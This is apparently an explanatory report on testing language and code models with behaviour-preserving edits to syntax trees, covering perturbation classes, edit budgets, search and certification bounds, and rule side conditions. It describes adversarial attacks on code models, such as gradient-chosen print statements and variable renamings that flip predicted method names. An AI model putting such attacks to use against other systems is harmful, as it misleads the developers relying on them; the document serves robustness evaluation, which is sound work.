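# Testing language and code models against perturbations defined on syntax trees

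## Syntax trees, surface text and what robustness means

A robustness test changes a model's input in a way that should not affect the answer and checks whether the model still answers correctly. When the input is a program, these changes preserve the program's behaviour, and researchers usually define them on its syntax tree, the structure that a compiler builds from the text. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) give an example of failure in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*. code2seq, a neural network that predicts a method's name from its body, correctly named one Java method `indexOfTarget`, but predicted `search` after the researchers added statements that print logging messages. A developer using such a model to navigate unfamiliar code would get different names for what is, for most purposes, the same method.

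Most early research on such failures concerned images, where the changes are too small for a person to see. In code, anyone reading the method can see the logging statements, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead require that a change not alter what the program does. This allows the use of metamorphic testing, a long-established software testing technique that checks a relation between two outputs when the outputs themselves are hard to check. For example, a tester can check that a program returns the same value for the sine of 1 and the sine of π − 1 without knowing what that value should be. To test a model of code, a tester rewrites a program without changing its behaviour and compares the model's answers before and after, so nobody has to label the new program by hand. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers that apply this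 technique to models of code.

### From text to tree

A compiler or interpreter first splits a program's text into tokens, such as names, operators, keywords and constants. The text `x+1` always gives three tokens (`x`, `+` and `1`). Li, Deng and Nie (2025) stress in *TokDrift* that extra spaces do not affect this step as long as the code remains valid. A parser then arranges the tokens into an abstract syntax tree, or AST. Its inner nodes stand for constructs such as conditionals and additions, and its leaves hold names and constants.

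The following Python function will serve as an example throughout. It returns `a + b` if `a` is positive and otherwise returns `b`.

```python
def f(a, b):
    if a > 0:
        return a + b
    else:
        return b
```

Its tree looks like this, with the node names of Python's *ast* module, the standard library's tool for building and editing such trees, and without some bookkeeping nodes:

```
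FunctionDef f
├── arguments: a, b
└── If
    ├── test: Compare
    │   ├── Name a
    │   ├── Gt  (>)
    │   └── Constant 0
    ├── body: Return
    │   └── BinOp
    │       ├── Name a
    │       ├── Add  (+)
    │       └── Name b
    └── orelse: Return
        └── Name b
```

Spaces, comments and redundant parentheses have no nodes here. `if (a) > 0:` gives the same tree as `if a > 0:`. A concrete syntax tree does have a place for all of these. The documentation of LibCST, a Python library for rewriting code without losing its layout, compares the two kinds of tree on the line `fn(1, 2)  # calls fn`. Slightly trimmed, they are:

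```
Abstract              Concrete

Call                  simple_stmt
├── Name fn           ├── power
├── 1                 │   ├── fn
└── 2                 │   └── trailer
                      │       ├── (
                      │       ├── arglist
                      │       │   ├── 1
                      │       │   ├── ,
                      │       │   └── 2      (after one space)
                      │       └── )
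                      └── newline            (after "# calls fn")
```

Python can print an AST back as code, but according to its documentation, the result may not match the original text. Parsing `f`, changing one comparison and printing the result may therefore also delete every comment and tidy the spacing. If the model's answer then changes, any of these changes could be the cause. Testers can address this by parsing and printing the original without the edit and using that version as the baseline, or by editing a concrete tree instead.

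Sentences have parse trees, of which there are two common kinds. A constituency tree groups words into phrases, and a dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. For "the movie bored critics":

```
Constituency             Dependency

Sentence                 bored
├── Noun phrase          ├── movie    (subject)
│   ├── the              │   └── the  (determiner)
│   └── movie            └── critics  (object)
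└── Verb phrase
    ├── bored
    └── critics
```

An edit to a sentence can work on either tree. In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) use three simple edits on constituency trees. The first deletes a leaf that holds a minor word such as "the" and moves its sibling up to take the parent's place, so the noun phrase "the movie" becomes "movie". The second splits a leaf in two and repeats its word, and the third replaces a word with a synonym. Most of the evidence comes from code, mainly because English has no interpreter to confirm that an edit preserved the meaning.

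### Surface edits and tree edits

A surface edit changes characters, words or tokens and ignores the syntax tree. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) describes several for English, such as deleting a minor word, which turns "They are at school" into "They at school", and swapping neighbouring vowels, which turns "house" into "huose". People can still understand both results, but the same kind of edit applied to `f` soon produces code that an interpreter can't run correctly.

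Suppose we want to rename the function `f` to `g`. Replacing every `f` in the text with `g` produces `deg g(a, b):` and `ig a > 0:`, which are not valid Python. Renaming it on the syntax tree changes only the name stored in the FunctionDef node and, in a larger program, the calls to the function.

A worse outcome is an edit that leaves a valid program with a different meaning. Swapping the two sides of `a > 0` in the text gives `0 > a`. The program still runs, but `f(1, 2)` now returns 2 instead of 3. A test that counted the model's new answer as a mistake would penalise the model for responding to a real change. The corresponding tree edit finds the Compare node, swaps its operands and reverses its operator, which gives `0 < a`. For numbers, this is equivalent to `a > 0`. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use this rewrite as their first example.

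Some surface edits to code are safe, such as adding a space before `+`, but choosing them requires knowing the grammar, because a space inside `return` breaks the program. A tree edit already takes the grammar into account, because it applies only where a particular construct occurs. It can still be unsafe if its conditions are too loose.

### The same program, and a class of them

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines "the same behaviour" as observational equivalence. Two bodies of code are observationally equivalent if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same exception and have the same effects on the outside world. They must also halt on the same inputs. The relation is transitive, so if each edit in a chain preserves behaviour, the whole chain does too. A tester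 can therefore check rules one at a time and then combine them freely.

The logging example does not quite meet this standard, because printing a message is an observable effect. Ramakrishnan and colleagues nevertheless count inserted print statements as semantics-preserving. This is reasonable when the task is to name a method, since adding a log message to `indexOfTarget` gives no reason to rename it. It would be less reasonable if the task were to predict what the program prints.

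The permitted edits turn one input into a set. In their 2021 paper Zhang and colleagues write S(x) for the set of inputs reachable from x, with x itself included, and call a model F robust on an input x with correct answer y if

```
F(z) = y   for every z in S(x)
```

That definition covers edits to strings and applies unchanged to trees. This report calls S(x) the perturbation class. For example, `f` might have two permitted edits, each usable once: reversing the comparison, and changing `a + b` to `b + a` (harmless if the inputs are numbers). The class then has four members, since each edit is either made or not. A model is robust only if it gives the right answer on all four.

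Classes are rarely this small. Twenty independent places with two versions each already give about a million programs. Renaming produces even more, because every name in the model's vocabulary is a candidate. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the two parameters of `f` alone allow roughly a hundred million combinations. For ordinary prose, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10^31 versions per film review that differ only in permitted word substitutions.

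For a classifier, y is a label. For a model that writes code, many different outputs can be right, so F(z) = y has to mean that the output is correct, for instance that it passes the tests. The correct answer sometimes changes with the input. If an edit renames a variable, the answer should use the new name, and the scorer has to translate it back. A model that gives the same wrong answer on every member of S(x) is consistent but not robust, and checking only for changed answers will not reveal the failure.

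### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

For a test set of n inputs, the two measures are:

```
clean accuracy  = share of the n inputs with F(x) = y
robust accuracy = share of the n inputs with F(z) = y for every z in S(x)
```

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues called robust accuracy "exhaustive accuracy", because checking it directly means testing every input in S(x). Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, since S(x) includes x itself.

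Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, shows that comparing accuracy before and after a single rewrite of each test input can be badly misleading. The task was to read a fragment of hardware-description code and write formal statements of how the circuit behaves, 295 behaviours in all. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a small open model, got 159 right (53.9%) on the original code and 188 right (63.7%) after a consistent renaming of the identifiers, so the renaming appeared to help. But 31 of the original 159 became wrong, while 60 others became right. The model got only 128 (43.4%) right both times. That is its robust accuracy for a class with just two members, the original code and the renamed code, and it is lower than either of the separate accuracies.

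### Sampling, searching and proving

With a class of 10^31 members nobody can compute robust accuracy by going through them all, and researchers have to settle for something less.

Sampling takes the least computation. The tester fixes a probability distribution over the class, draws some members and averages the results. Mahmud and colleagues do this for coding agents, comparing how often an agent fixes a bug in the original code with how often it fixes the same bug in randomly rewritten versions. Their estimates come with confidence intervals and describe what a user might see if real code varied the way the distribution does, but they are a poor guide to the worst case. A model that fails on exactly one of the fifty members of every class has an average accuracy of 98% and a robust accuracy of zero. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that someone who picks out the versions on which the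 agent does worst can only cause more damage than their random generator does.

Searching means deliberately looking for a bad member, often using the model's own gradients, which indicate which changes to the input would raise the model's error most. This can lower a model's score much more than choosing members at random. On a set of Java methods, code2seq has an F1 score of 41.4, where F1 measures the overlap between the predicted name and the true one. The score fell by 3.8 points when Ramakrishnan and colleagues inserted a print statement with a randomly chosen string, and by 10.2 points when they used gradients to choose the string. Finding one bad member proves that the model is not robust on that input, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is, because the search may have missed it. The share of inputs for which a search finds no bad member is therefore an upper bound on robust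 accuracy.

A proof works from the other side. It covers a set of possibilities at least as large as the class and shows that the model's answer is right on all of them, which yields a certificate for that input. Because the larger set includes cases that no permitted edit can produce, a proof can fail on an input where the model is in fact robust. The share of inputs with a certificate is thus a lower bound. (Papers that talk about worst-case loss have the directions reversed, since a higher loss is worse: search bounds it from below and proof from above.)

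When the class of perturbations is small, we can compute all of these and compare them. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues did so for a Tree-LSTM, a neural network that combines the words of a sentence by following its parse tree. They used film reviews with five grades of sentiment, and the class allowed deleting up to two minor words and replacing up to two words with synonyms. Figures are percentages of the test set.

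| | Ordinary training | Training aimed at certification |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 50.3 | 46.4 |
| Right on all members that a search tried | 39.9 | 43.4 |
| Robust accuracy, by checking every member | 33.8 | 41.9 |
| Certified | 4.1 | 30.9 |

For the ordinary network, the search overestimated robust accuracy by about six points and the proof underestimated it by almost thirty. The network classified every version of a third of the reviews correctly, but a reader who saw only the certified figure would think it nearly useless under these edits. Training the network to make the proof easier brought the bounds much closer together but somewhat reduced its clean accuracy. When classes are too large to enumerate, only the bounds are available. For another of their networks, which read reviews as plain word sequences, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to five repeated words and five synonyms,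 so the largest class had around 10^10 members. That network's robust accuracy lies between 41.7% and 67.6%.

### Trees edited, tokens read

All of this treats F as a function of programs, but few models take in a program as a tree. A language model reads subword tokens, pieces of text that its tokenizer learned from how often character sequences occur together. These often cross the boundaries between the programming language's own tokens. Li and colleagues give the example of `.factorial`, which one model receives as `.factor` followed by `ial`. With a space after the dot, which Python ignores, the model receives `.` and ` factorial` instead, and this change alone turned a wrong translation of the program into a correct one. They also tested nine models with rules that change spacing or the capitalisation style of names. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate of the nine, the correctness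 of its output changed on 6.09% of the inputs that a rule altered.

The size of an edit to the tree is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the model's input. Wrapping the body of a function in an error handler adds one construct to the tree but can shift the indentation of every line. Models that take trees as input have the same problem. For example, code2seq takes a sample of paths between leaves of the AST, and a single edit can alter many of them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that this is why code2seq gained less from their robustness training than a model that takes plain tokens. Tree edits are also harder to apply in practice, because the code must be parsed, edited and converted back before it is given to the model, and gradients do not pass through a parser.

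The mismatch also makes failures hard to explain. Aditi's harshest test only added redundant parentheses, which kept the logic and the order of the rest of the code and, if anything, made the grouping clearer. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still lost 21.8% of the behaviours it had got right, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite lost 27.0%. Both are small, compressed models, and the margins are wide because the test used only 40 programs (10.5% to 34.1% for Qwen). The experiment could not show whether the failures came from the tokenizer, patterns learned from typical code or the compression.

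## How a class of tree edits is specified

To specify a perturbation class, a tester needs a list of permitted edits and a limit on their use. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write a single edit, which they call a transformation, as a function:

```
t : R × X → X
```

X is the set of programs, treated as syntax trees, and R is the set of parameters. The function t takes a parameter and a tree and returns a tree. Renaming `a` in the example function `f` requires a parameter, the new name. Swapping the sides of `a > 0` requires none, so t ignores its first argument. The definition doesn't require t to preserve meaning, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that a transformation could also introduce the typos and bugs that programmers make. A tester who wants only semantics-preserving edits has to ensure that each rule preserves meaning.

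A rewrite rule usually defines the transformation. For the comparison swap, it might look like this:

```
pattern          Compare(left, >, right)
replacement      Compare(right, <, left)
side condition   both sides are numbers, and evaluating them has no other effect
```

### Sites and program sketches

A rule can often match in several places. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, use this small function to explain what they call a site:

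```python
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

The rules rename local variables and insert print statements. The function has five sites where they can apply: the variables `b` and `r`, and three positions for a print statement (before, between and after the two lines). `b` occurs twice but counts as one site, because renaming it has to change both occurrences. An attacker then chooses which sites to use and what to put there. In the example, renaming `b` to `world` and printing "set" at the end change a model's predicted name for the function from `foo` to `delete`.

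The running example `f` also has five sites if we allow four rules: renaming a parameter, swapping the sides of a comparison, swapping the branches of a conditional while negating its test, and swapping the operands of `+`. The sites are the two parameters, the comparison, the conditional and the sum.

A program sketch separates the choice of structure from the choice of names. The tester applies the edits but leaves a hole wherever a parameter belongs. With all three swaps made and both parameters open, the sketch of `f` is:

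```
def f(●1, ●2):
    if not 0 < ●1:
        return ●2
    else:
        return ●2 + ●1
```

Holes must receive the same name if they share a number, and different names otherwise. Ramakrishnan and colleagues built their tool so that each transformation leaves only one hole. Their dead-code rule, for example, inserts `if (false) { int ● = 0; }`, and their renaming rule replaces the name of a randomly chosen variable with a hole. Sketches are useful because only the structural edits need a parser. Once the sketch exists, only tokens remain to be chosen, which suits the gradient-based searches used on ordinary text.

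### Why string distance is the wrong limit

String edit distance is the minimum cost of the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. It is a poor way to limit edits to code because a small distance doesn't mean that the program behaves the same. Renaming `a` in `f` is one tree edit, but it changes three tokens, since the name appears in the parameter list, the comparison and the sum. Changing `>` to `<` replaces only one character but changes the function's results, so a limit loose enough to permit the renaming also permits this edit.

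*Faster Algorithm for Bounded Tree Edit Distance in the Low-Distance Regime* (2025) notes a more general weakness: comparing trees as flattened strings ignores their hierarchy. Tree edit distance takes the hierarchy into account by counting operations on nodes, but doesn't solve the problem here. *OpenClassGen* (2025), a collection of Python classes for research on language models, uses it to compare generated code with reference code. The similarity of two syntax trees is

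```
1 − (cheapest set of node insertions, deletions and renamings) / (nodes in the larger tree)
```

If each parameter has its own node, the tree of `f` has 16 nodes. Renaming `a` gives a similarity of 1 − 3/16, or about 0.81. Changing `>` to `<` gives 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94, so the harmful change still looks smaller than the harmless one. Counting applications of the four rules gives a more sensible picture:

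| Change to `f` | Tokens edited | Nodes edited | Rule applications | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `a` | 3 | 3 | 1 | same |
| `a + b` to `b + a` | 2 | 2 | 1 | same for numbers |
| Negate the test and swap the branches | 5 | 6 | 1 | same |
| `>` to `<` | 1 | 1 | no sequence of the rules produces it | different |

A budget meant to count sites can easily end up counting tokens. Srikant and colleagues describe their budget as a number of sites, but their formula adds up the tokens marked for change. Read literally, it counts renaming `b` in `foo` as two changes.

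### Sequences of k edits

The simplest suitable limit is a total number of edits. Ramakrishnan and colleagues apply transformations one after another, each with its own parameter:

```
q(x) = t_k(r_k, ... t_2(r_2, t_1(r_1, x)) ...)
```

A k-adversary is an attacker who finds the sequence q of k transformations that maximises the model's loss, a measure of its error. A model is k-robust if it withstands this attacker. Because every sequence has exactly k steps, the class may not include the original program. Adding a transformation that does nothing ensures that the original is included, since a sequence can then make at most k changes.

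How large is such a class? Suppose that the parameters of `f` can take new names from a list of 1,000 that does not include `a` or `b`. The first parameter has 1,000 options and the second has 999, which makes 999,000 versions with both names changed. Each of the three swaps is either made or not, which multiplies this by 8 and gives 7,992,000. If a parameter may also keep its old name, there are another 16,008 versions, for a total of 8,008,008. All of them are within five edits of the original:

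| Edits allowed, at most | Versions of `f` |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2,004 |
| 2 | 1,007,007 |
| 3 | 4,010,008 |
| 4 | 7,009,008 |
| 5 | 8,008,008 |

Nearly all of this comes from the names, since there are only eight structures. In a longer program with more rules, the number of structures also becomes a problem. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use eight transformations, which allow 32,768 sequences of length five even before any holes are filled, so they tested only a random sample for k = 5.

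The number k says little about how varied the class is. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, try to measure this for clone detectors, models that judge whether two programs do the same thing. They define the distance between two programs as one minus the detector's score for their being equivalent. The k-step diameter of a set of transformations is the largest distance between any two programs that k-step sequences can produce from x. To measure the set's diversity, they compare this diameter with the average diameter after removing one transformation:

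```
diversity = diameter of the full set / average diameter with one transformation left out
```

A ratio close to 1 means that removing any one transformation weakens the set only slightly. The ratio depends on the detector and the program as well as the rules, so a ranking of rule sets may not hold for other detectors or programs.

Hooda and colleagues count only eight distinct kinds of transformation in the earlier work they review. They had a language model invent 20 more and write each one as a program that rewrites other programs. These rules have no explicit side conditions, so the researchers ran unit tests on the output instead. They tried each rule on 1,000 programs and counted how many it changed without causing a test to fail. One rule succeeded on 840 programs and another on only 11. A long list of rules can therefore add little to the class of edits for a particular program,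 although every program in the sample had at least nine rules that worked.

### How hard it is to find the worst member

Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst member of a k-edit class is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. They contrast this with the corresponding problem for images, which is NP-complete and so probably easier.

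The proof uses finite automata, machines that read a string one letter at a time and move between a fixed number of states. An automaton accepts a string if it finishes in one of its accepting states. Deciding whether there is a string that every automaton in a given collection accepts is known to be PSPACE-complete, and the proof translates this problem into a question about edits.

The translated program has one variable for each automaton, set to that automaton's starting state. There are two transformations. The first takes a letter as its parameter and replaces every state with the state its automaton would enter after reading that letter, so a sequence of edits spells out a string. The second does nothing, which allows for strings shorter than k. The loss is 1 if all the variables hold accepting states and 0 otherwise, so an attacker can reach a loss of 1 exactly when there is a string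 that all the automata accept.

For example, suppose one automaton accepts strings whose length leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and another accepts strings whose length leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The program starts as `v1 = 0; v2 = 0`. Each edit adds one to both numbers, except that `v1` goes from 2 back to 0 and `v2` from 4 back to 0. The loss stays at 0 for thirteen edits and becomes 1 at the fourteenth, so the attacker cannot tell from the loss that they are getting closer. With a third automaton that requires a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, the loss stays at 0 until the 104th edit.

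The theorem has limited relevance to actual tests. Its proof sets the edit budget k to n^m, where m is the number of automata and n is the number of states in the largest, so the budget grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ramakrishnan and colleagues test with k = 1 and k = 5, and for any fixed k, the number of edit sequences grows only polynomially with the number of choices at each step. The proof also uses a specially constructed loss function rather than that of a trained network. The theorem shows that the problem has no efficient general solution for long chains of edits, unless many problems that look hard are in fact easy. With one or two edits, the main obstacle is the size of the vocabulary.

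### A separate budget for each rule

A single total treats all edits alike. With k = 4, an attacker could delete four words from a short sentence, when the tester would have accepted two deletions and two synonyms. The language that Zhang and colleagues introduced for strings in 2020 avoids this by giving each rule its own budget:

```
S = {(T1, δ1), ..., (Tn, δn)}
```

Each transformation T is a pair (φ, f). The match function φ picks out the pieces of the input that T may change, and the replacement function f returns the set of possible replacements for a piece. The number δ is the most times that T may be used. For example, a transformation that deletes minor words matches "are" and "at" in the sentence "They are at school". When δ is 1, the class contains the original, "They at school" and "They are school". When δ is 2, it also contains "They school".

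All edits apply to the original input in parallel, and the pieces they match must not overlap. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with "This house is nice", one rule that changes "nice" to "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and another that swaps neighbouring vowels. If each rule is used at most once, there are three choices for the adjective and two for "house", so the class has six members. None of them contains "plaesant", because the vowel rule cannot act on a word that the synonym rule has inserted, as it could if the edits were applied in sequence.

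If a rule has m separate sites and v replacements for each, a budget of δ allows this many versions:

```
1 + m·v + C(m,2)·v² + ... + C(m,δ)·v^δ
```

Here C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i sites out of m. With a budget of two, twenty sites with one replacement each give only 211 versions, compared with about a million without a budget. Separate budgets can also limit a single rule that produces many versions. If we allow each of the three swaps in `f` once and let both parameters be renamed, we get the full 8,008,008 versions. Allowing only one renaming reduces this to 16,008 and still includes all eight structures.

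Zhang and colleagues extended the language to parse trees in 2021, using the three leaf edits described earlier. Extending it to programs is harder. In the string version, a match is one unbroken stretch of the input, but the occurrences of a variable are scattered. A rule that matches each `a` separately would produce broken versions of `f` in which only some of the occurrences have changed. Matches also cannot overlap, so it matters how much of the tree each one covers. If a match covers everything below the node that the rule rewrites, swapping the branches of `f` rules out the other two swaps, which lie inside the conditional, and only five of the eight structures remain. Rules that edit single leaves lose little in this way.

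The restriction makes analysis easier because each part of the input is involved in at most one edit. Zhang and colleagues can split a budget into smaller cases according to how many times each rule is used. A budget of one deletion and one synonym substitution, for instance, gives four cases: neither, only the deletion, only the synonym, or both. At a node with two children, they consider every way of dividing the edits between the left and right subtrees. Their proofs of robustness build on this division into cases.

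### A probability distribution over versions

A budget says which programs are in the class but nothing about how likely each one is. Mahmud and colleagues want to know how a coding agent does on average over rewritten versions of a whole repository, so they need a distribution. They write it as a program in VDL, the Variant Distribution Language. VDL has variables, conditionals and loops over finite sets, together with two kinds of random draw: `choose(n, X)` picks n elements of a set, and `unif(a, b)` picks a number between a and b. The function `cand` lists the candidate sites of a transformation in a file. The following program swaps one randomly chosen comparison:

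```
S  := cand(swap, file, ⊥)
S' ~  choose(1, S)
rewrite(swap, file, S', ⊥)
```

Only two of the 14 transformations need a keyword. These two insert decoys, either an unused string or a method that does nothing, using terms from the description of the bug that the agent has to fix. For the other 12, the symbol ⊥ takes the keyword's place.

Their experiments use a longer program, the untargeted generator. Leaving out the keyword part, it amounts to this:

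```
chosen ~ choose(3, all 14 transformations)
for t in chosen:
    p ~ unif(0, 1)
    F ~ scan(p, ∞)         every file that the reference fix changes,
                           and each other source file with probability p
    edit(t, ⊥, F, 0.7)     rewrite 70% of t's sites in each file of F
```

Because p is drawn at random, the number of other files that a transformation covers is equally likely to be anything from none to all of them, so some versions differ from the original in a few places and others almost everywhere. If p were fixed at one half, each transformation would cover about half of these files in nearly every version of a large repository.

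The generator produces only some of the possible combinations of permitted edits. In a covered file with ten sites for a transformation, it rewrites seven, which it can choose in 120 ways. It rounds up, so if a file has only one site, it always rewrites that site. About 40% of the versions involve at least one of the two decoy transformations. For these, the generator draws up to five keywords and limits each one to ten files, including those that the reference fix changes. Mahmud and colleagues added this limit because agents often noticed the decoys and restored the original code.

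Changing one line of the generator lets researchers test a different question. Mahmud and colleagues describe versions that vary the share of rewritten sites from 10% to 90%, leave the files the agent has to fix unchanged, or use only rewrites that a developer might plausibly make. They have not run these versions, but the design would let them attribute a difference in results to the one thing that changed.

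With so many possible generators, it would be tedious to prove separately that each one preserves behaviour. Proposition 1 in their paper covers all of them at once. Any repository that a well-formed generator can produce has the same files and the same tests as the original and is observationally equivalent to it. (A generator is well-formed if every construct receives the right type of value, such as a set of files where it expects one.)

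The proof goes through the constructs of the language one by one. Assignments and random draws do not change the repository. Only `rewrite` can change it, and it changes only the contents of a source file, at sites where the transformation applies. The result is equivalent to the original by the definition of a semantics-preserving transformation. Conditionals, loops and sequences combine finitely many such steps, so their results are also equivalent, because equivalence is transitive. The proof assumes that all 14 transformations are safe at every candidate site. If one of them is not, the proposition no longer applies to any generator that uses it.

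The order of the steps can affect which versions are produced, but not whether they are equivalent. For example, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop creates a new site for the rule that unrolls `while` loops. VDL therefore goes through transformations and files in a fixed order and looks up the candidate sites in the repository as modified so far.

### A catalogue of rules

All these methods start from a list of rules, which researchers have mostly assembled from earlier papers. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) offers a more orderly list, called Systematic Code Transformation (SCT), and uses it to test clone detectors. The paper sorts SCT's 51 rules, which it calls operators, by the level of code they change: words (identifiers and constants), statements (expressions, declarations and ordinary computations) or control structures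 (conditionals and loops).

They also sort them by the kind of change. Reordering moves existing parts around without altering them. Redundancy adds or removes parts that make no difference to behaviour and leaves the rest in place. Replacement covers everything else. The table gives the number of operators of each type and an example, mostly in the style of Java or C:

| | Reordering | Redundancy | Replacement |
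|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0 | 2: `5` to `(5+0)` | 7: rename `n` to `k` throughout |
| Statement | 3: `a+b` to `b+a` | 6: insert `int t=0;` | 11: `a<b` to `b>a` |
| Control | 1: exchange two cases of a `switch` | 4: insert `if(false){int t=0;}` | 17: `for` loop to `while` loop |

Of the four rules for `f`, only swapping the operands of `+` counts as reordering. The comparison swap is a replacement because it also changes the comparison operator, and the branch swap is a replacement because it also negates the test. Replacements make up 35 of the 51 edit operators, so a single result for "replacements" covers very different edits.

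A finer unit is the family, which contains all operators with the same target and kind of change. Operators in the same family can still produce different code. To convert `if (x==1 || x==2) B` into a `switch`, one operator lets both cases share a single copy of B, while another gives each case its own copy. Xu and colleagues treat these as separate operators and find that they can cause a detector to fail on different programs. Describing a test only as "converting conditionals" therefore omits a detail that can affect the result.

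Many operators also come in opposite pairs, such as adding and removing a redundant `+0`, so combining them carelessly would undo earlier edits. When Xu and colleagues apply all 51 operators to a program, they start with deletions and contractions, then reorder and convert structures, and finish with expansions, renamings and insertions. They also block an operator from acting on code that its opposite has just produced. This procedure produces one heavily rewritten version for each random seed and does not search through the class.

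Eight of the operators can add code indefinitely. `5` can become `(5+0)`, then `((5+0)+0)` and so on, so the class is infinite unless a limit is set. To study the effect of repetition, Xu and colleagues apply one such operator in rounds. Each round applies it at most once at each original site and never to newly inserted code, and program length is capped. SCT also makes only local changes. It does not alter a function's interface, move code between functions, substitute one library call for another or replace an algorithm with a different one that gives the same answers.

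## When a tree edit leaves the meaning unchanged

VDL's guarantee depends on each of its 14 transformations being safe wherever it applies. Ideally, a tester would give the original and edited programs to a tool that decides whether they behave the same. No such tool can exist for programs in general. To see why, let `program` be any code that takes no input, raises no errors and has no effect on the outside world, and compare these two functions:

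```python
def p():
    program()
    return 0

def q():
    return 0
```

`p` and `q` are equivalent exactly when `program` eventually halts, because otherwise `p` never returns. A tool that decided equivalence could therefore decide whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Hooda and colleagues cite a more general theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, to explain why nobody can build a perfect clone detector.

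These results concern arbitrary programs. Equivalence is easy to prove for some pairs, and a tool could in principle try every input to a loop-free function of two 32-bit integers. A rewrite rule also avoids the problem, because the tester argues once that the replacement is equivalent to the pattern whenever the side condition holds, and then only has to check that condition at each place the rule is applied.

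The side condition then becomes the difficult part to check. Whether two operands are always numbers is also undecidable in general, so a tool has to use a conservative approximate check. Mahmud and colleagues skip a site whenever they cannot establish the condition from the code. This excludes some safe edits, so the perturbation class is smaller, but the test is still valid.

### What side conditions have to rule out

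All four rules for the example function `f` need conditions that are easy to miss. Swapping the operands of `a + b` is safe for numbers, but `"ab" + "cd"` gives `"abcd"` while `"cd" + "ab"` gives `"cdab"`. Passing a string to `f` would cause an error at `a > 0`, before the sum, but a programmer can define a class that supports this comparison and whose addition depends on the order. Mahmud and colleagues run a type inference tool and swap the operands only if both have types for which the operation commutes. The parameter types cannot be inferred from the code of `f`, so their rule should not swap `a` and `b`.

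Swapping the branches can change what the function does if the rule negates the test by replacing `>` with `<=`. For ordinary numbers, `not (a > 0)` means the same as `a <= 0`. But floating-point arithmetic also has the value NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as subtracting infinity from infinity. Every order comparison with NaN is false, so `not (a > 0)` is true and `a <= 0` is false. When `a` is NaN and `b` is 1, the original `f` returns 1. With the branches swapped under `not (a > 0)`, it still returns 1, but under `a <= 0` it computes the sum and returns NaN.

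Reversing `a > 0` to `0 < a` is safe even if `a` is NaN. Applying the same rule to any comparison is riskier because it changes which side Python evaluates first. Suppose `it` is an iterator that yields 2 and then 1. The test `next(it) > next(it)` compares 2 > 1 and is true, but after the swap, `next(it) < next(it)` compares 2 < 1 and is false. The conditions that Mahmud and colleagues list for this rule exclude chained comparisons such as `0 < a < 5`, but would allow this swap.

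Renaming the parameter `a` breaks any caller that writes `f(a=1, b=2)`. The earlier count of about eight million versions of `f` therefore holds only if no caller passes arguments by name. Mahmud and colleagues never rename parameters, and they leave alone any local variable assigned more than once.

Some rules introduce names that may already have another meaning. VDL's loop rule turns `for x in items: use(x)` into roughly this:

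```python
it_qzkfa = iter(items)
while True:
    try:
        x = next(it_qzkfa)
    except StopIteration:
        break
    use(x)
```

If the module has its own function called `next`, perhaps to show the next page of results, the rewritten loop calls that function instead of Python's. The rule therefore skips the loop if a surrounding scope redefines `iter`, `next` or `StopIteration`, and it adds a random suffix to the new variable's name. Loops in Java and C have a different trap, which Xu and colleagues describe:

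```java
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (x[i] < 0) continue;
    total += x[i];
}
```

Converting this `for` loop to a `while` loop moves `i++` to the end of the body. The `continue` then skips it, and the loop never gets past the first negative number.

Programs can also inspect their own structure, which programmers call reflection. In Python, `locals()` returns a function's local variables by name, so `"{total}".format(**locals())` fails if a rule renames `total`. `locals()` also returns any unused variable that a rule adds. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) describes renaming variables and adding dead code as edits that need no semantic analysis. That is nearly true of a short, self-contained function but not of a large Python repository. Mahmud and colleagues don't add unused strings to functions that inspect their local variables, or unused methods to several kinds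 of class, including those built on Pydantic, a data-validation library that reads the contents of a class. They do this because a single variant can rewrite thousands of sites, so a rule that is rarely unsafe is still likely to fail somewhere.

### Why passing tests is not proof

Mahmud and colleagues have no formal proof that their 14 transformations are safe. Instead they use differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same tests and compares the outcomes. They applied each transformation by itself at every possible site in three Python projects:

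| Project | Purpose | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy | symbolic mathematics | 12,994 |
| sqlfluff | checking SQL code | 10,060 |
| xarray | labelled arrays | 19,917 |

Every transformation left the outcomes of all 42,971 tests unchanged. The researchers also check each rewritten repository before giving it to an agent, and discard it unless the tests that expose the bug still fail and the tests that passed on the original still pass.

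These checks catch only differences that a test exercises. For `f`, the tests `f(1, 2) == 3` and `f(-1, 2) == 2` run every line, but both still pass when an edit changes the condition to `a <= 0` and swaps the branches. Only a test with NaN would expose the error. A large test suite makes such gaps less likely, and the three projects are varied, but another repository may use a Python feature that none of them uses.

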